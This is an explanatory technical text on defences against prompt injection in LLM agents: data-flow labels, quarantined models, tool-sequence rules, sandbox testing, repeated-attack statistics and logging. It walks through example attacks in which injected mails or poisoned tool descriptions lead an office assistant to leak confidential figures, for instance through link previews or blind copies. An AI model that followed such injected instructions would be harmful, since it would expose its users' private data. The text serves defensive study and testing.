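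A stricter rule removes sensitive tools as soon as the model has read untrusted text. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but it no longer has any harmful tools to call. Costa and colleagues tested a similar rule. After an agent had read untrusted text, the host refused consequential calls and allowed outgoing messages only if every recipient was entitled to read the content. None of the attacks succeeded, but the agent's completion rate on chat tasks fell from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent. Under such a rule, the office assistant might be unable to convert a document for the rest of the session after opening one outside email.

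### Labels and hidden text in FIDES and CaMeL

Data-flow tracking is less crude because it checks which text could have influenced a particular call. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system of this kind called FIDES. It gives every piece of text a label with two parts. One part marks the text as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When a model combines two texts, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

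$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y$$

Here $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the permitted readers of the two texts. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one text, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The host can check two rules before it runs a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** only trusted text influenced the decision to make the call and the arguments that matter for security.
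- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data may read it, as under the audience rules for chat channels.

Kolluri and colleagues require a trusted action for calls that change something. For calls that send data out, they accept either rule.

With labels alone, one stranger's mail would still make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables, so that the planning model sees only a variable's name. Suppose the employee wants a summary of the latest three mails sent to Dana in chat:

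1. The planning model calls the mail tool. The host stores the mails under the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of that variable. A second, quarantined model, which can't call any tools, reads the mails and writes one. The host stores it as `#query_llm_0`.
3. The planning model writes a call to send `#query_llm_0` to Dana. The host inserts the text and checks the rules.

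An instruction in one of the emails reaches only the quarantined model. It can distort the summary, but it can't make the planning model write another call.

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading even more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the entire plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and passes outside text to a quarantined model, which extracts the values the plan needs. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and the system checks these against a policy at every tool call.

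A plan might have the agent read a chat channel, extract Bob's address and send him a message. Someone who posts in the channel can't change these steps but can supply a false address. The policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES lets the planning model read a variable and plan its next step from the contents, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the host then restricts later tool calls.

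### What the rules guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data can't flow directly to a place outsiders can observe. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent posts in one channel when a merger is going ahead and in another when it isn't, anyone who sees both channels can tell which is true, even though neither post contains confidential text.

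The proof also depends on complete tracking. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a paper on the theory of such systems, argues that such a guarantee holds only for what the system tracks, and gives examples of gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Neither system ensures that an answer is true. For example, a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary without breaking any rule.

Both systems trust tool descriptions, which is a more serious limitation for remote tools. In the support-channel attack, the host would treat the converter's poisoned description as trusted text, so the post would count as a trusted action. The summary would go out if passing one of the two rules were enough, but requiring both would stop it, because the vendor's staff are not allowed to read the employee's mail. A poisoned description could still trigger actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a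 file, so a company that tracks data flows also needs pinning.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without attacks to find out how much work the rules prevent. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Rules, with all text visible to the planning model | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
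| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Both agents with rules stopped every attack that the researchers considered real. Hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent complete many of the tasks that the rules would otherwise have prevented, except in travel, where the rules rarely interfered and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

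Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while Kolluri and colleagues report that systems of this type have completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks. They also object to the usual comparison, in which the protected agent must work without human help but the unprotected one may take any action without asking. Real products ask for approval before many actions, so a company should also count how many approval requests the rules make unnecessary. With o3-mini, adding labels and rules to an ordinary agent reduced approvals from about 48 to 32 without reducing the number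 of completed tasks.

### Two requests to the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant used FIDES, and calls that send data out had to satisfy one of the two rules. The employee asks how to claim a train fare, and the search returns the stranger's travel guide, with its instruction to post finance figures in the project channel:

1. The host labels the mail untrusted and stores it in a variable.
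2. The planning model opens the variable instead of passing it to the quarantined model. The conversation is now untrusted.
3. The model follows the instruction and searches chat for the figures. The host allows this because searching doesn't send anything out, and labels the result as readable only by members of the finance channel.
4. The model writes a call to post the figures in the project channel. The host refuses, because untrusted text influenced the call and some members of the project channel may not read the figures.

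If the attacker had chosen a channel whose members may all read the figures, the permitted-flow rule would have allowed the post. The chat service's link preview could still have sent the figures to the stranger's website.

Later the employee asks, "Make PDFs of the drawings that the supplier's mail lists." The mail is genuine and lists three drawings on the shared drive. The model has to read the mail to identify them, so the call to the converter isn't a trusted action. The call also fails the permitted-flow rule because the drawings' label doesn't include the vendor. The host therefore blocks the call, even though the employee asked for the conversion. The host can't tell from the labels whether a mail lists these drawings or the salary file.

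If the employee had named the drawings in the request, the host would have allowed the conversion. The employee could instead endorse the mail, which changes its label to trusted. One endorsement can replace many approvals, as in an example from Kolluri and colleagues where the user endorses a mail containing a ten-item to-do list instead of approving ten calls. But an endorsement covers everything in the mail, including text that the employee overlooked or couldn't see.

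FIDES can also limit the supplier's influence without an endorsement, by making the quarantined model choose from a fixed list, such as the files in the supplier's own folder. The company can allow such answers in sensitive calls. A hostile mail could then make the agent convert the wrong drawing, but not the salary file. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the completion rates above don't include any benefit from it.

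### Successors from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its planning model is given the labels and rules, so it can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. It can also choose whether to request the user's endorsement. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without human help, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent, compared with 75.7).

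On WASP, a test for agents that use websites, attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. The tasks suited it because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and never had to base its plan on what other users had written.

Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with CaMeLoT, a program that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps all the steps the plan could take and tests them against rules about their order. One rule might require approval before every call that sends a file to the converter. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the model, which can then add the missing approval. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached the call, possibly after many other steps. The check simplifies loops,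 so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't replace checks at run time, because some facts, such as who may read a file, may not be known until then.

Such limits still reduce how much an agent gets done. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its own conditions on tool calls with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points, even when a simulated person approved the calls that needed approval. Microsoft (2026) now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

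### Rules for combinations of calls

A company can also write rules about which tool calls may follow one another. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that collects facts about each tool from its description, source code and behaviour in test runs. Before each call, the system compares these facts with what the current task permits and what the agent has already done.

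In ToolGuardian's worked example, one tool reads database records and another updates a project on GitHub. Both are harmless, and the task allows each separately. ToolGuardian blocks the update if it follows the database query, because private records could reach an outside service. The office assistant would need a similar rule for calling the converter after reading the merger channel.

ToolGuardian decided correctly in all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so they treat this as a check that the program applies its rules correctly, not as an estimate of its performance in a company. A simpler version without rules for combinations still handled all 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight sequences. A language model given the same facts but no explicit rules was right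 in 15 of the 20 scenarios.

The runtime tests used facts from the tools' source code, but the company doesn't have the converter's source code. The company does know that every conversion sends a file to the vendor, and it could write a rule based on that. More facts aren't always better. When ToolGuardian screened tools for admission, adding facts from source code made it reject two of eight harmless tools, because they had powerful functions that an attacker could also use.

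### What existing products leave uncovered

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 defences for MCP with 49 kinds of attack. It assigned each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest, such as the model, the host, the network connection or the registry. Most products scan tools before use or monitor calls. The survey found the largest gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain that delivers tools and updates.

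No product covered more than 38 per cent of the attacks that the host should stop. The host is also the fallback when a tool changes after approval, because a registry can check only what a publisher has submitted. For the network connection, the best product covered 50 per cent of the attacks. The paper's text lists every other product at zero, but its table lists two at 25 per cent. The claim about the supply chain is harder to accept, because the same table shows one product covering all the attacks in the registry layer and another covering 83 per cent.

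"Covered" here means that a product is in a position to stop an attack, even if no one has measured whether it does. A company can use the survey to find parts of its system that no product covers, but it still has to test the covered parts.

### Testing in a copy of the system

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it behaves inside a different agent program. The company should therefore test the whole office assistant, in a copy where mistakes do no harm:

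1. Set up the same host, model, settings and approval rules with test accounts for mail, chat and the drive. Replace the converter with a server that the company controls and that sends the same tool definitions.
2. Put a different invented secret in each private source, so that a leaked secret identifies where it came from.
3. Run some ordinary tasks and record what the assistant does. Without this baseline, a tester can't tell an attack's effect from normal behaviour.
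4. Make one change at a time, run the tasks again and check the effects.
5. Combine the changes, since a guest and a hostile mail together may open a path that neither opens alone.

The basic test uses three changes:

| Change | Result if the limits work | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the converter's description without sending a notification | The host blocks the tool before the model reads the new text | The model's input and the test converter's log |
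| Add an outside guest to the project channel | The Friday summary contains nothing that the guest may not read, or the assistant doesn't post it | The channel as the guest sees it |
| Mail an instruction from an outside account, then ask a question that retrieves it | The assistant answers the question and no secret leaves | The mail server, every chat channel and a test website named in the instruction |

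The last column matters because a transcript contains only what the model wrote and what the tools returned. It would not show the blind copy that a tool like postmark-mcp adds to an email, or the request that a link preview sends after the assistant's call has finished. A transcript can also contain an alarming call that the host refused to run.

Automatic graders produce both false positives and false negatives. Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the host had blocked the call. *Bounded Agents* describes cases in which the injected call ran, but AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure because the data it targeted wasn't available yet. Testers should record separately whether the model wrote the call, whether the host ran it and whether a secret leaked.

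The company should repeat the test after every update to the model, the host or the approval rules. It also needs to vary the wording of the hostile mail.

### From one attempt to two hundred

A clean test result is easy to overrate. In the framework tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, the best model fell for 2 of 465 attacks, or 0.43 per cent. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

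$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 200 attempts, this gives

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{465}\right)^{200} \approx 58\%$$

An outsider can easily send 200 mails, so a rate that sounds negligible for one message may be unacceptable for a mailbox.

The 58 per cent figure is imprecise because it rests on only two successes. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.05 to 1.5 per cent, so the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts could be anywhere from about 10 to 96 per cent.

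Real attempts also aren't independent. If an agent resists a particular email today, it will probably resist an identical one tomorrow. At one extreme, a rate of 0.43 per cent could mean that one setup in about 230 fails every time and the others never do. Two hundred attempts against the same setup would then be no more likely to succeed than one.

The rate also changes over time. An attacker who gets feedback can reword each new mail, as the successful teams in the mail contest did over hundreds of attempts. The company may also change the model, add a tool or let a guest into a channel, any of which can raise or lower the rate.

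Some developers now publish rates for repeated attacks in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat relays figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. They concern an agent that operates a graphical screen:

| Attempts | Attacks that had succeeded, without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | Not reported by VentureBeat |
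| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79 per cent after eight attempts. It took 200, probably because some test situations were much harder to attack than others. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the success rate depends on the setting as well as the model.

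Newer models resist attacks better in at least some settings. Digital Applied (2026), quoting the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the risk depends on what the rate counts, which readers can check in the card. If 0.41 per cent of single attempts succeed, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 56 per cent. If the rate is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer.

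Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, released together with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. None of these tests involved the office assistant's combination of mail, chat and a remote converter, so they can help the company choose a model but can't replace its own test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies here.

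### What the logs have to keep

When a limit fails, a list of tool calls is rarely enough to show why. Matsuoka explains that a backdoor in the model, a planted memory, a poisoned tool description and an injected mail can all lead to the same sequence of calls. Each needs a different remedy, so an investigator has to know what the model had read. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) notes that MCP doesn't require anyone to log even the tool calls, so the company can't rely on the protocol for a record of what the model read.

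For every run of the model, the office assistant's host should keep:

- the versions of the model, the host, the settings and the approval rules
- the full text of every tool definition in the input, with its hash and the time of the fetch
- the employee's request, and the exact text of every mail, message and file that a tool returned
- each tool call, whether the host ran it, and the result
- the members and guests of a channel at the time of each post
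- every approval, including what the prompt displayed and who answered it
- any labels on the data and the rule that allowed or blocked a call

The host has to save the text itself, not just a link to it, because people can edit chat messages and a tool's vendor can replace its description, although a sender can't change a delivered email. To save space, the host can store each text once and refer to it by its hash.

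The company also needs records that the agent and its tools can't write, such as the mail server's log. An investigator could compare these with the record of the agent's calls to find a blind copy that the mail tool added or a post that doesn't match any call.

Searching these records for copied text finds only some attacks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's actions, stresses that harm can come from a text's influence and not just its content. For example, an email could cause the assistant to send out the salary file without any of the email's words appearing in the outgoing message.

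*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that looks for the influence of outside text on an agent's actions, including influence that passes through the agent's memory into a later session. In 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, it traced the path from outside text to a sensitive action substantially better than a method modelled on FIDES. NeuroTaint works on recorded sessions, so it can explain a leak but not prevent it.

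Narayan and colleagues propose monitoring a running agent for suspicious sequences of events. Their design would raise an alarm if, for example, a tool definition's hash changes and an outgoing message soon follows. They haven't built it yet, partly because they lack recorded sessions in which harmless-looking calls together form an attack.

Complete logs create a risk of their own, because they gather the employee's mail, private channels and confidential files in one place. The assistant should have no tool that can read or change the logs, and the company should decide in advance who may open them and when to delete them.
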